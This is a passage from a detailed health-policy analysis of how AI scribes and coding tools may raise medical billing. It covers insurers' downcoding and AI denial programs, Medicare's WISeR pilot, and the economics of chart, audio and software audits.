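Reading the charts would show which codes are false, but it might not settle the dispute. Suppose 15 of the 25 correct additions were for women who needed only routine checks. The hospital could then correctly say that 58 percent of the new codes were accurate, while the insurer could correctly say that 77 percent involved no extra care.

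If the insurer's charts were typical, the audited hospital system gave an anemia code to at least about a fifth of the women who did not meet the insurer's criteria, compared with 2 percent for the imaginary tool. Coders would be unlikely to miss random mistakes on that scale, so the system more likely applied a looser definition of anemia than the insurer did. That definition could have come from an AI tool, a consultant's advice or the hospital's own doctors.

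## What happens when insurers answer with their own AI?

Insurers cannot read the chart behind every claim, so many use software to flag claims that look too high. Some pay less before anyone has opened the chart. An insurer saves money when its software rejects a correct code, just as a hospital gains money when its software adds a false one.

### Cigna's one-level cut

On October 1, 2025, Cigna began paying for some level 4 and 5 clinic visits as if the doctor had billed them one level lower. The policy applies when "the encounter criteria on the claim" do not support the higher level, wording the American Medical Association quoted in a letter asking Cigna to withdraw the policy (AMA, 2025). *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* (Pierce, 2025) reports that Cigna searches twelve months of claims for doctors who consistently bill higher levels than their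 peers, particularly for diagnoses that rarely make a visit complex. Cigna's examples include earache and sore throat, according to *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (Cantrell, 2025).

Cigna lowered the billing code for these visits without first looking at the documentation. It told Maryland's regulators that it lowered the code on its own assessment, paid the smaller amount, and left the doctor to send more information on appeal, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026). Dai and colleagues instead write that Cigna lowers the code unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level.

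A diagnosis is a poor guide to the level of a single visit. Suppose the 68-year-old woman from the earlier example comes in with a sore throat, and the doctor also reviews her diabetes and blood pressure and renews both prescriptions. The correct code is 99214, even if the claim lists the sore throat first. The doctor could also have chosen the level by time, which no diagnosis code shows. Cigna has a stronger case against a doctor who bills nearly every sore throat at level 4, because unusual patients are unlikely to explain a whole year of such claims.

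Comparing doctors with their peers works less well against AI scribes, because it can catch early adopters but not an increase across the whole profession. If a scribe raises one doctor's share of level 4 visits by 5 percentage points, that doctor may stand out, but if scribes do the same for every doctor, the peer average rises too and nobody stands out.

Cigna says the policy follows the AMA's own guidelines and affects few doctors. According to Cantrell, the company expected almost 99 percent of the clinicians in its network to be unaffected, along with more than 97 percent of those who bill level 4 and 5 visits.

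### What an appeal is worth

When the policy began, doctors had to fax their records to Cigna to appeal. A doctor with at least five lowered claims can ask to leave the program, although Pierce reports that the doctor must first have appealed five decisions. Cigna then checks a sample of the claims against the records and grants the request if the doctor billed at least 80 percent of the lowered claims correctly. A doctor would therefore stay in the program even if Cigna had been wrong to lower 75 percent of those claims.

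Many doctors will find that a single appeal is not worth the trouble. At Medicare's 2026 office prices, lowering a 99214 to a 99213 costs the doctor $40.42. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites an estimate that a provider spends $20 to $30 on each request for an insurer's advance approval of treatment. If an appeal also costs about $25, it pays only when

chance of winning × $40.42 > $25,

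which means a chance above 62 percent. A doctor with an even chance would do better to accept the lower payment. Commercial prices are often higher, which would make more appeals worthwhile, but a low number of appeals still does not show that the insurer was right.

### Other insurers, and the states' response

Aetna has extended a similar program from 12 pilot states to its commercial plans everywhere it sells them except Louisiana, according to *The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements* in Becker's ASC Review. In November 2025, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts began reviewing doctors who routinely bill at high levels. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Illinois planned to start downcoding both office and hospital visits in July 2026 (Becker's Payer Issues, *BCBS Illinois to tighten E/M billing rules*).

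Anthem Blue Cross of California proposed comparing the billing of doctors whose patients are about equally sick, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *How 3 insurers are trying to tighten E/M billing oversight*. That is fairer to doctors with many complex patients. But if Anthem measures sickness by recorded diagnoses, an AI scribe that adds diagnoses will also make a doctor's high visit levels look normal. Anthem postponed the proposal while California's regulator reviewed it, and Cigna paused its own policy for some health plans there.

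The sums are larger in hospitals. In April 2026, Jefferson Health sued Aetna, alleging that the insurer automatically paid the lower observation rate for inpatient stays of one to four midnights, even when physicians had documented the need for admission. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

Maryland has gone furthest against automatic downcoding. Its regulators fined Cigna $80,000 in March 2026 and ordered it to stop, after a complaint from the state medical society. At Medicare's prices, Cigna would save that much by downcoding about 2,000 visits, so the fine alone would hardly deter a large insurer. Hille and Bazos (2026) report in *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* that Cigna also had to reprocess every affected claim back to October 1. The regulators looked at the state's four other largest insurers and did not find them downcoding.

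Maryland insurers can still challenge a code. Under the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026), an insurer that reasonably suspects a wrong code may ask for the record before it pays. If an audit has found a pattern of improper coding by a provider, the insurer may demand records with each claim. Either way, the insurer has to see the evidence before it reduces the payment, which moves some of the burden of a mistaken suspicion from the doctor to the insurer.

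Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that insurers in Indiana may not use AI to downcode a claim unless a health professional reviews the patient's record. Doctors there can also combine several disputed claims in one appeal, according to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026). This could matter more than the restriction on AI, because ten combined claims are worth about $404 at Medicare's prices, so even a long appeal can recover its cost.

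From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act* will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision. Insurers may still use software to choose the claims, but they may not downcode based on the diagnosis alone. The reviewer only has to consider what the doctor submitted with the claim, and nobody has to examine the medical records unless the doctor disputes the decision. A hurried reviewer could approve the software's suggestions as readily as some doctors accept a scribe's draft. The act also exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

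### Who gains as each side responds

Dai and colleagues predict that the extra revenue from AI scribes will not last. Clinics that adopt scribes early bill more, and insurers respond with audits, downcoding and lower base rates when they renegotiate contracts. Clinics that adopt late then receive the lower rates without the earlier gain.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose an insurer pays all clinics $100 a visit, and a scribe raises a clinic's billing per visit by 3 percent, about as much as at UCSF. Each time the average rises, the insurer cuts its prices until the average is $100 again:

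| | Clinic with a scribe | Clinic without one |
|---|---|---|
| Half of clinics adopt scribes | $103.00 | $100.00 |
| The insurer cuts its prices | $101.48 | $98.52 |
| Nearly all clinics adopt, and the insurer cuts again | $100.00 | $97.09 |

In the end, the clinics with scribes earn what they did at the start, minus the price of the scribe. No clinic can save money by canceling its scribe, because its revenue would fall to $97.09 a visit. The scribes would still save doctors time, so the spending is not all waste.

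Only the early steps have happened so far. Billing has risen modestly among clinicians with scribes, and insurers have begun to downcode, although their policies target high billing from any cause. Lower base rates and losses for late adopters remain predictions. The nearest thing to a price cut is Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's plan to halve payment for some office visits on the same day as a minor procedure. The insurer said it was concerned about paying twice for the same evaluation, not about AI.

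Who loses depends on how insurers respond. Cigna's program targets doctors who bill more than their peers, so it should mostly spare a clinic that has never used an AI scribe. A general price cut would hurt that clinic most. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that clinics and hospitals without these tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. But the federal data it cites cover hospitals' use of predictive AI, so they are only indirect evidence about scribes.

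MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage plans' risk scores will still be about 4 percent too high in 2026, even after Medicare's correction, which suggests that regulators won't adjust the scores as quickly as Dai and colleagues expect.

### What the Peterson workshop adds

In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute brought together senior people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. The institute warned in its April report that AI may increase the work of paying for care without reducing its cost. Much of the discussion was about prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. Each round of paperwork costs the provider $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50.

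Both sides now use AI to write and process these requests. The institute found no evidence that this had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the AI was included. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems send each other more and more messages about one request. Suppose a request used to take one round, which cost the two sides $70 in total. If AI halves the cost of each round but the systems go through three, the total rises to $105.

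News coverage has said that providers in the institute's working group agreed with insurers that coding intensity had risen, but the institute's report attributes that view only to the insurers.

The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, and can make them more candid. A hospital executive's admission that scribes raise bills would be stronger evidence than the same statement from an insurer, because it goes against the hospital's interest. One insurer's representative conceded to the hospitals that patients really are sicker and that AI records more of their illness, and concluded that prices would have to come down.

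But outsiders cannot ask an anonymous speaker which tool a hospital used or how anyone measured the increase. The testimony is a good reason to compare billing before and after adoption, but it adds little to the studies that have already done so. A hospital could also agree that its coding intensity had risen without admitting that the new codes were wrong.

### When the measure is money not paid

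An insurer is supposed to refuse to pay for treatment that a patient doesn't need. It can easily measure how much it saves by denying claims, but that figure rises whether the denials were right or wrong. Goodhart's law therefore applies to insurers too, because an insurer that tries to raise this figure can do so by denying care that patients need.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving the hospital. In a November 2023 lawsuit, the estates of two Medicare Advantage members alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and cut off care, and that more than 90 percent of the denials were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but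 allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed.

A high reversal rate is not the tool's error rate, because patients appeal only some denials and probably choose the strongest cases. The Peterson Health Technology Institute gives figures for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage that show how much this matters. Patients and doctors appeal 12 percent of denials and win 82 percent of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturn

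0.12 × 0.82 ≈ 10 percent

of all denials. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, about 10 percent were wrong. If all of those were wrong too, the figure would be 98 percent. Somebody would have to review a random sample of the other denials to narrow that range.

Cigna's PxDx reviews used much simpler software, which flags a claim when the diagnosis is not on Cigna's list for that test or treatment. A company doctor then had to sign the refusal. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) drew on internal documents and interviews with former executives to show that doctors signed without opening patients' files. One former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Cigna has defended PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment and said it applies to care patients have already received. A refusal may then leave patients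 with the bill, and the signature of a doctor who has not read the file does not show whether the refusal was correct.

Pressure to work quickly can also weaken a more careful review. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Cigna tracked how long its doctors spent on each decision. Day kept finding errors in the files that nurses had prepared, including a newborn's request that listed the mother as the patient. If she had not corrected it, the request would almost certainly have been denied. She said her managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one former employee's account, but it resembles what United's overworked reviewers told investigators in Massachusetts, although rushed checks there allegedly let United receive payments it should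 not have, while at Cigna they allegedly kept payments from being made.

Contracts can create the same pressure even when no one asks for a wrong decision. EviCore reviews treatment requests for large insurers and has promised them $3 in savings for every $1 they spend on it, according to *Inside the Company Helping America's Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Under some contracts, EviCore becomes responsible for paying the claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore spends less, EviCore keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer.

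A former EviCore salesman said insurers asked about "controlling the spend" but never asked outright for more denials. That phrase is as vague as a hospital's request to capture all appropriate revenue. In Arkansas, EviCore fully or partly refused almost 20 percent of requests, compared with about 7 percent in Medicare Advantage. The gap suggests that EviCore is stricter, but insurers may send it the kinds of treatment that doctors most often overuse.

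Insurers can argue that some refusals are necessary. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites estimates that prior authorization cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. Doctors who are paid for each procedure have a reason to recommend too many, so someone has to be able to refuse. That is a reason to have a reviewer, but it doesn't justify paying the reviewer more for refusing.

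### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare itself began paying reviewers in this way on January 1, 2026. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. Six technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Before the pilot, traditional Medicare required advance approval for very few services.

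The companies receive a percentage of the spending they avert. In the *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm calls this a departure from prior authorization laws, which generally restrict tying pay to coverage decisions. For a claim reviewed after treatment but before payment, CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* bases the company's payment on what Medicare would have paid for the denied service, then applies a discount, a payment rate, and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed.

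Hanson describes two further safeguards in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

Losing the payment is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a company would keep $300 for refusing a procedure, and r is the chance that the patient appeals and wins. The refusal is worth

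$300 × (1 − r)

on average, while an approval is worth nothing. If r is 10 percent, as in the Medicare Advantage figures, the refusal is worth $270. Even at 90 percent it is worth $30. A doubtful refusal therefore always pays better than an approval, unless it also reduces what the company earns on its other cases or puts its contract at risk. The accuracy adjustment could do this, but only if CMS catches mistakes that nobody appeals.

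CMS had to intervene early. Hanson reports that between January and March 2026 it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) cites doctors and patients who called the pilot "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the program's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) concludes from about 1,000 pages of them that the pilot has caused widespread delays and denials, and describes reports of harm to patients. The foundation opposed CMS in court, and complaints do not show how often things went wrong. The letters are stronger evidence, because CMS runs the pilot and had no reason to exaggerate its problems.

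The pilot has clearly reduced the use of the services it covers. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six pilot states with others over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and the other targeted services by about 20 percent. Services outside the program did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation. The database included patients who were not in Medicare, so use may have fallen more among those the program covers.

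The figures cannot show how many of the procedures no longer performed were ones patients needed. Most of the targeted services have a reputation for offering little benefit, but Levin-Scherz notes that some patients might benefit from them. Some of the decline may also reflect backlogs or doctors who stopped requesting approval. The companies would look equally successful on this measure whether they refused only useless procedures or slowed every request.

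CMS defends the pilot as a way to spend Medicare's money on care that improves patients' well-being. It also says that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers, so a company that refuses a covered service is breaking the program's rules. In its notice announcing the pilot (Federal Register, 2025), CMS cites evidence that its earlier prior authorization programs helped significantly reduce spending on the services they targeted. The savings from WISeR may still be modest. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending it covers, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that much of the growth in that spending came from rising prices, which prior authorization does not directly affect.

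## Which audits can detect the drift?

Claims can show that a hospital's codes are rising, but somebody has to read charts, listen to visits or test the software to find out whether the new codes are wrong. The cheapest audits therefore reveal the least about accuracy:

| Audit | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening claims for outliers | A hospital or doctor whose codes rise much faster than others' | A rise that happens everywhere at once | Little, because the payer already has the claims |
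| Screening claims for discordance | Coded severity that rises without matching treatment | False codes for illnesses whose treatment doesn't appear on claims | Little, plus a clinician's time to choose the treatments |
| Random chart review for clinical validity | Diagnoses that fail accepted medical criteria | False statements that nothing else in the chart contradicts | A trained reviewer's time for every chart |
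| Comparing visit audio with the signed note | Statements in the note that have no basis in the conversation | Examinations and decisions that nobody mentioned aloud | More reviewer time, and storage of private recordings |
| Testing the tool | Codes that change when only the payment information or the tool changes | Staff habits, unless the test takes place in a working clinic | The vendor's cooperation and a set of expert-coded cases |

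### Screening claims

Blue Cross insurers used three of these methods on the anemia code. Wennberg and colleagues report that the share of all admissions with the code rose from 5.8 percent in 2022 to 10.9 percent in 2024 at one hospital system, but only from 4.5 to 5.1 percent at other hospitals in the same market. The researchers also compared codes with transfusions, and the local insurer reviewed that system's maternity charts and found that most of the diagnoses did not meet its criteria.

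Reading the charts was essential, because a screen also flags hospitals that have done nothing wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospitals overcode badly and a screen catches 40 of them. If it also flags 5 percent of the other 950, or about 48, more than half of the flagged hospitals would be innocent. An insurer would do more harm by cutting payments to every flagged hospital than by using the list to decide whose charts to read.

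Outlier screens also miss a software update that raises codes across most of a market, because the average rises too. An insurer could compare one vendor's clients with another's, but claims do not show which software a hospital used.

Hospitals can learn to pass a discordance screen. If an insurer looks for iron treatment alongside an anemia code, a coding tool could prompt staff to order iron tablets whenever it suggests the code. The treatment would then appear on the record whether or not the patient needed it.

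### How many charts are enough?

A random sample lets an auditor estimate the error rate among all of a hospital's charts. For an error rate p and a margin of error m, the auditor needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

charts, where 1.96 is the value for 95 percent confidence. If about 10 percent of codes are wrong and the auditor wants to be within 5 percentage points, that comes to 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 138, or about 140 charts. At $34 a chart, the illustrative cost of a nurse's review used earlier, the audit would cost about $4,800. The size of the hospital hardly matters, so a small clinic needs nearly as many charts as a large one.

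It takes many more charts to show that a new tool has made coding worse. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from p₁ to p₂, the auditor needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

charts from each period. For a rise from 10 to 15 percent, that is 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680 charts before the tool arrives and 680 after, at a total cost of about $46,000. A rise from 10 to 12 percent would take about 3,800 charts in each period, or roughly $260,000 in all.

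If a hospital system bills 5,000 anemia codes a year, each worth $2,217, a 5-percentage-point rise in the error rate would cost payers about $554,000 a year, so the smaller audit would be well worth its cost. A 2-point rise would cost payers about $222,000, which is less than the cost of detecting it. Small changes may therefore go unnoticed at a single hospital even if they add up to large sums nationally.

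These figures hold only if reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss 20 percent of unsupported codes and wrongly reject 5 percent of supported ones, true error rates of 10 and 15 percent will look like 12.5 and 16.25 percent. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 1,370 charts in each period, twice as many as before.

Reviewers who distrust the tool may also judge its charts more harshly. The auditor can prevent this by mixing charts from before and after the tool was introduced, hiding the dates and fixing the medical criteria in advance. The sample should cover many doctors, since one doctor's charts tend to share errors, and it should include charts without the code being audited. Otherwise the audit will find false diagnoses but no missed ones, and a hospital that corrected its under-coding will get no credit.

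### When the tool wrote the note

An auditor normally treats the signed note as evidence for the code. That works less well when an AI tool drafted the note, because the note and the code can contain the same mistake. If a doctor says a patient might have heart failure and the AI scribe records the diagnosis as confirmed, a coding tool that reads the note will code heart failure. An auditor who reads the same note will find that it supports the code.

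Suppose 80 percent of a hospital's codes are true, and 95 percent of true codes pass a chart review. When doctors write their own notes, perhaps 30 percent of false codes also pass, so a code that passes is true 93 percent of the time. If a tool writes a supporting sentence for almost every code, 90 percent of false codes might pass. A code that passes would then be true 81 percent of the time, barely more than the 80 percent an auditor could assume without opening the chart.

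A better audit uses evidence the tool did not write, such as laboratory results, pharmacy records and nurses' notes. A patient's hemoglobin values can show whether she had anemia, whatever the tool wrote in her note, but not how difficult her clinic visit was. For visit levels, the best independent evidence is usually the recording of the visit.

Dai and colleagues propose detecting "chart-stuffing" through random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. They also want hospitals to switch off automatic acceptance so clinicians have to review each diagnosis and billing element. Trilliant Health argues that insurers who suspect fraud could already check, since scribes create a digital record of every visit. However, insurers can use that record only if the vendor keeps it.

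Comparing recordings with notes is slow. If a reviewer needs 25 minutes per visit, 140 visits will take 58 hours. Recordings also miss some of the doctor's work. A doctor may examine a patient in silence or read test results after the patient leaves, and that time can count toward the level of the visit. A doctor may also mention an old illness aloud mainly so that the software will record it. The audio would then match the note even though the illness played no real part in the visit. Dai and colleagues therefore say that payers' audits should test medical necessity.

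Denial rates, which UCSF took as reassuring, are an even weaker check. Suppose an insurer denies 8 percent of correct claims and 10 percent of false ones, because it rarely reads the notes. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, the insurer denies 76 correct claims and 5 false ones, or 81 in all. If false claims double to 100, it denies 72 correct claims and 10 false ones, or 82. A hospital would need more than a million claims from each period to detect that difference reliably.

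### Four tests of the tool

Testing the tool directly avoids some of these problems, because the tester can change one thing and keep the patient the same. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026) describes a test of this general kind led by the Veterans Health Administration. It gave 11 AI scribes standardized primary care visits and compared their notes with clinicians' notes. The AI notes scored lower on every measure of quality. The test measured note quality, not billing, but it shows that a large buyer can run many products on the same visits.

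A buyer could use such visits for a version of the payment experiment described earlier. The tool would process each recording with and without access to the patient's insurer, the prices and any revenue prompts. The buyer should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. The buyer should also compare the notes as well as the codes, because what a scribe writes down could support higher billing. This experiment is still a proposal for commercial scribes, and the closest published work is Amazon's study of coding styles.

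Another test counts the codes a tool proposes to remove as well as those it proposes to add. Chen and colleagues counted errors in both directions, but only against the hospital's own codes. In a proposed version, experts would take 200 correctly coded charts, delete a true code from 100 and insert a false code in the other 100. If the tool restored 90 of the missing codes but flagged only 15 of the false ones, it would be much better at finding codes that could add revenue than codes that should be removed.

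Counting the tool's proposals in daily use is easier, but the counts are harder to interpret because an accurate tool should propose more additions than removals at a hospital that under-codes. If a random chart review finds 60 missing codes for every 40 unsupported ones, a tool that proposes 95 additions for every 5 removals is probably failing to flag many of the unsupported codes.

A tool might also treat patients differently depending on who pays. To check, a tester could submit the same 500 charts twice, changing only the insurer from traditional Medicare to a Medicare Advantage plan. Suppose the tool proposes an extra diagnosis for 40 charts only when the insurer is Medicare Advantage, and for 15 charts only when it is traditional Medicare. If the insurer made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tests.

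Insurers have different coding rules, so some differences would be legitimate, and experts should list those before the test. Reviewers would then check whether the remaining extra diagnoses are true. A tool that finds real illnesses only when they increase payment is still serving revenue, even if none of its codes is false. In another proposed version of the test, an insurer or hospital would compare similar real patients who have different coverage, but the patients might differ in ways that the records don't show.

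None of these laboratory tests shows what doctors and coders do with the suggestions. To find out, a health system could introduce the tool at its clinics in random order. With 12 clinics, it could draw lots and add three each quarter, then compare the clinics that have the tool with those still waiting. Every clinic would get the tool within a year.

Parts of this proposal have been tried. In the staged rollout that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors did not choose when to start. In 2025, Lukac and colleagues published a randomized trial of scribes, which Smith and Judeh cite on clinicians' workload. The proposal would combine a random starting order with random chart or audio reviews in every clinic, so that the health system learns whether any extra codes are correct. Twelve clinics may be too few, because a billing course at one could noticeably change the result.

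### What Medicare's recovery audits achieved

The best evidence on what audits accomplish comes from Medicare's recovery audits of hospitals. Four private firms, each covering one region, used software to pick suspicious claims. A nurse or coder then read the hospital's records, and the firm kept 9 to 12.5 percent of the payments it corrected. In 2011, 57 percent of these reviews found no error, 37 percent found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6 percent found too little.

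In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) compared neighboring hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between audit firms' regions, where one firm audited much more than the other. Before 2011, the hospitals had followed similar trends. That year, Medicare let the firms start challenging unnecessary admissions. For each extra percentage point of its admissions audited in 2011, a hospital admitted 1.9 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012.

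Most of the savings came from these missing admissions and not from refunds. Shi's 2023 working paper gives the sums per hospital for one extra percentage point of audits, counted up to 2015:

- cost of the audits: $88,000
- refunds that Medicare kept: $232,000
- total savings, including admissions that no longer took place: $2.08 million

Medicare therefore saved about $24 for every dollar it spent, and 89 percent of the savings came from deterrence. The figure would have been $29 if Medicare had not returned part of the refunds in a settlement with hospitals.

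Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Subtracting this and the cost of the audits leaves $740 to $790. Most of the hospitals' spending was a one-time expense in 2011, partly for software that checks whether an admission is medically necessary. Their admissions stayed lower in 2014 and 2015, even as Medicare cut back the audits, which it paused to investigate complaints from hospitals and others.

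Shi used a 2013 rule to test whether fewer admissions harmed patients. The rule barred the firms from questioning the necessity of any stay that lasted past two midnights, counted from arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrived just after midnight was less likely to reach the second midnight than one who arrived just before, and so was more likely to face an audit. Florida hospitals began admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. Among patients of moderate severity, admissions fell by up to 25 percent, but return visits to a hospital within 30 days did not increase. The data did not include deaths, so this is good but incomplete evidence that the audits mostly prevented unnecessary stays.

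The $24 return may not apply to audits of AI coding, because the firms were mainly looking for unnecessary short stays. A hospital has to change its care to avoid such an audit, but it might avoid a coding audit just by writing a fuller note or leaving out true diagnoses that an auditor might dispute. A study of coding audits would need to count these omitted diagnoses, much as Shi counted return visits.

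*Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* (Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, 2022) is closer to the AI problem because it studies order-entry systems, which can fill a chart with standard templates and let doctors copy text from earlier records. Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems* gives the example of a tuberculosis template that also lists heart disease. If nobody deletes that line, the hospital appears to have treated a sicker patient than it did.

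Using data from four states between 2004 and 2013, Ganju and colleagues estimated that these systems raised Medicare payments by $1 billion a year. Recovery audits reduced this increase most where the auditors had learned to recognize templates, pasted text and cloned records. AI-written notes could get past these auditors, because a language model can word the same unsupported diagnosis differently in every chart.

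In *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?*, Joiner and Lin (2025) used audit results and found little relation between electronic records and overpayment. They analyzed 3.5 million audits from 2009 to 2015 and found that hospitals with advanced systems had 11.7 percent fewer underpayments, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*. Joiner and Lin conclude that the software made coding more complete without inflating bills.

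The fall in underpayments supports them. The lack of extra overpayments is weaker evidence, because the firms chose which claims to audit and many of their audits examined whether the patient needed to be admitted. Auditors might also have missed a false diagnosis from a template because the note appeared to support it. Electronic records could have corrected some bills and inflated others, so both studies may be partly right.

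### Auditing Medicare Advantage diagnoses

Medicare checks private plans' diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits. CMS chooses some of a plan's members and asks for medical records to support the diagnosis categories it paid for. One valid record is enough to support a payment.

These audits have been very slow. The last significant recovery was for payments made in 2007, according to Ferraina (2026) in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, a CMS memo to plans. Audits of payments from 2011 to 2013 found that 5 to 8 percent were too high, but CMS had not started collecting the money by January 2026. In March, CMS (2026) published its results for 2014 and 2015 and began auditing payments for 2020. Plans had until August 28 to send their records, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and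 Instructions*.

Payments for 2020 depend on diagnoses from 2019, well before AI scribes became common. CMS intends to start a new round of audits about every three months. If it takes the years in order, it will reach 2024 payments, which depend on 2023 visits, in about March 2027. CMS warns that it may go out of order.

The samples are also small. CMS plans to check 35 to 200 members per contract. If each member had one diagnosis and 10 percent of the diagnoses were wrong, a sample of 200 would measure the error rate to within about 4 percentage points, but a sample of 35 would measure it only to within about 10 points. Real audits are more complicated because members have several diagnoses with different prices.

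The main dispute is over extrapolation, which means applying the error rate in the sample to everyone in the contract. In the inspector general's audit of a Humana contract in Louisiana, unsupported diagnoses in the sample had cost Medicare more than $550,000, but the estimate for all such codes in the contract was more than $10 million, according to WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025). The inspector general recommended recovering only a little over $5 million, mainly because CMS's rules did not allow extrapolation for the earlier of the two years.

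Without extrapolation, RADV audits barely deter anyone. In a contract with 50,000 members, a sample of 200 includes one member in 250, so an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,400 would cost the plan $13.60 in repayments on average. With extrapolation, an audited plan would have to return roughly everything it gained but would pay no penalty on top, so a plan that expected to escape some audits could still come out ahead.

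A 2023 CMS rule allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onward. Healthcare Dive reports that the government expected it to recover about $4.7 billion over ten years. Ferraina cites federal estimates of about $17 billion in overpayments every year, so even the full rule would have recovered less than 3 percent of the overpayments made over a decade.

Humana sued because the rule also dropped a correction called the fee-for-service adjuster. Medicare uses claims from traditional Medicare to set the price of each diagnosis, and some of the diagnoses on those claims are wrong too. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code, but only 90 have diabetes and cost an extra $3,000 each. Medicare will set the price at the average across all 100, which is $2,700.

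A private plan with the same error rate receives 100 × $2,700 = $270,000, exactly what its 90 real diabetics cost. If an audit takes back $27,000 for the 10 wrong codes, the plan ends up $27,000 short, even though the original payment matched its costs. The adjuster would let the plan keep payments for errors up to the rate in traditional Medicare. CMS accepted this argument in 2012, according to the 2025 ruling in *Humana Inc. v. Becerra*.

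Insurers have a fair point if their error rate is no higher than traditional Medicare's. But a plan with 20 wrong codes in 100 would receive the same $270,000 for patients who cost only $240,000, and it should have to return most of the $30,000 difference even with the adjuster.

CMS initially justified dropping the adjuster with its own study. After insurers obtained the data and attacked the study, CMS relied in the final rule on a legal argument that the law doesn't require the adjuster in audits (WilmerHale, *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications*, 2025). In September 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because of this change in justification. The court found the procedural error "not harmless" (Crowell & Moring, *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*), but it did not decide whether the law requires an adjuster.

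The government appealed, and its *Defendants' Reply Brief* (2026) argues that the final rule used the same rationale as the proposal. Economists and health policy scholars support the government, and their lawyers at AGG call the audits a critical way to find unsupported codes. The Fifth Circuit's order in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) scheduled arguments for October 5, 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. CMS could also write a new rule that answers the Texas court's objections, as Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* points out.

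CMS is continuing the audits and says it will obey the ruling as long as it remains in effect. CMS had not decided whether to extrapolate when it issued its guidance for the 2020 audits.

A government victory would make the audits more costly for plans but no better at detecting false notes. In the Louisiana audit, most unsupported diagnoses were past illnesses that the plan had reported as current. Some clinicians in Irvine said their AI scribe made a similar mistake. If the scribe writes that an old illness is current and the doctor signs the note, the plan has a record that appears to support the payment. CMS plans to give its human coders an AI tool to speed up their reviews, but that won't help them catch the error if the false note is the only record they see.

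### Checks before the bill goes out

Smith and Judeh propose that hospitals check AI-assisted records after coding but before sending the claim. At that point, staff can still correct the record and can see the combined effect of the scribe, the summaries and the coding software. The authors' affiliations include Accuity, a company that reviews hospitals' documentation and could profit if hospitals adopted the idea.

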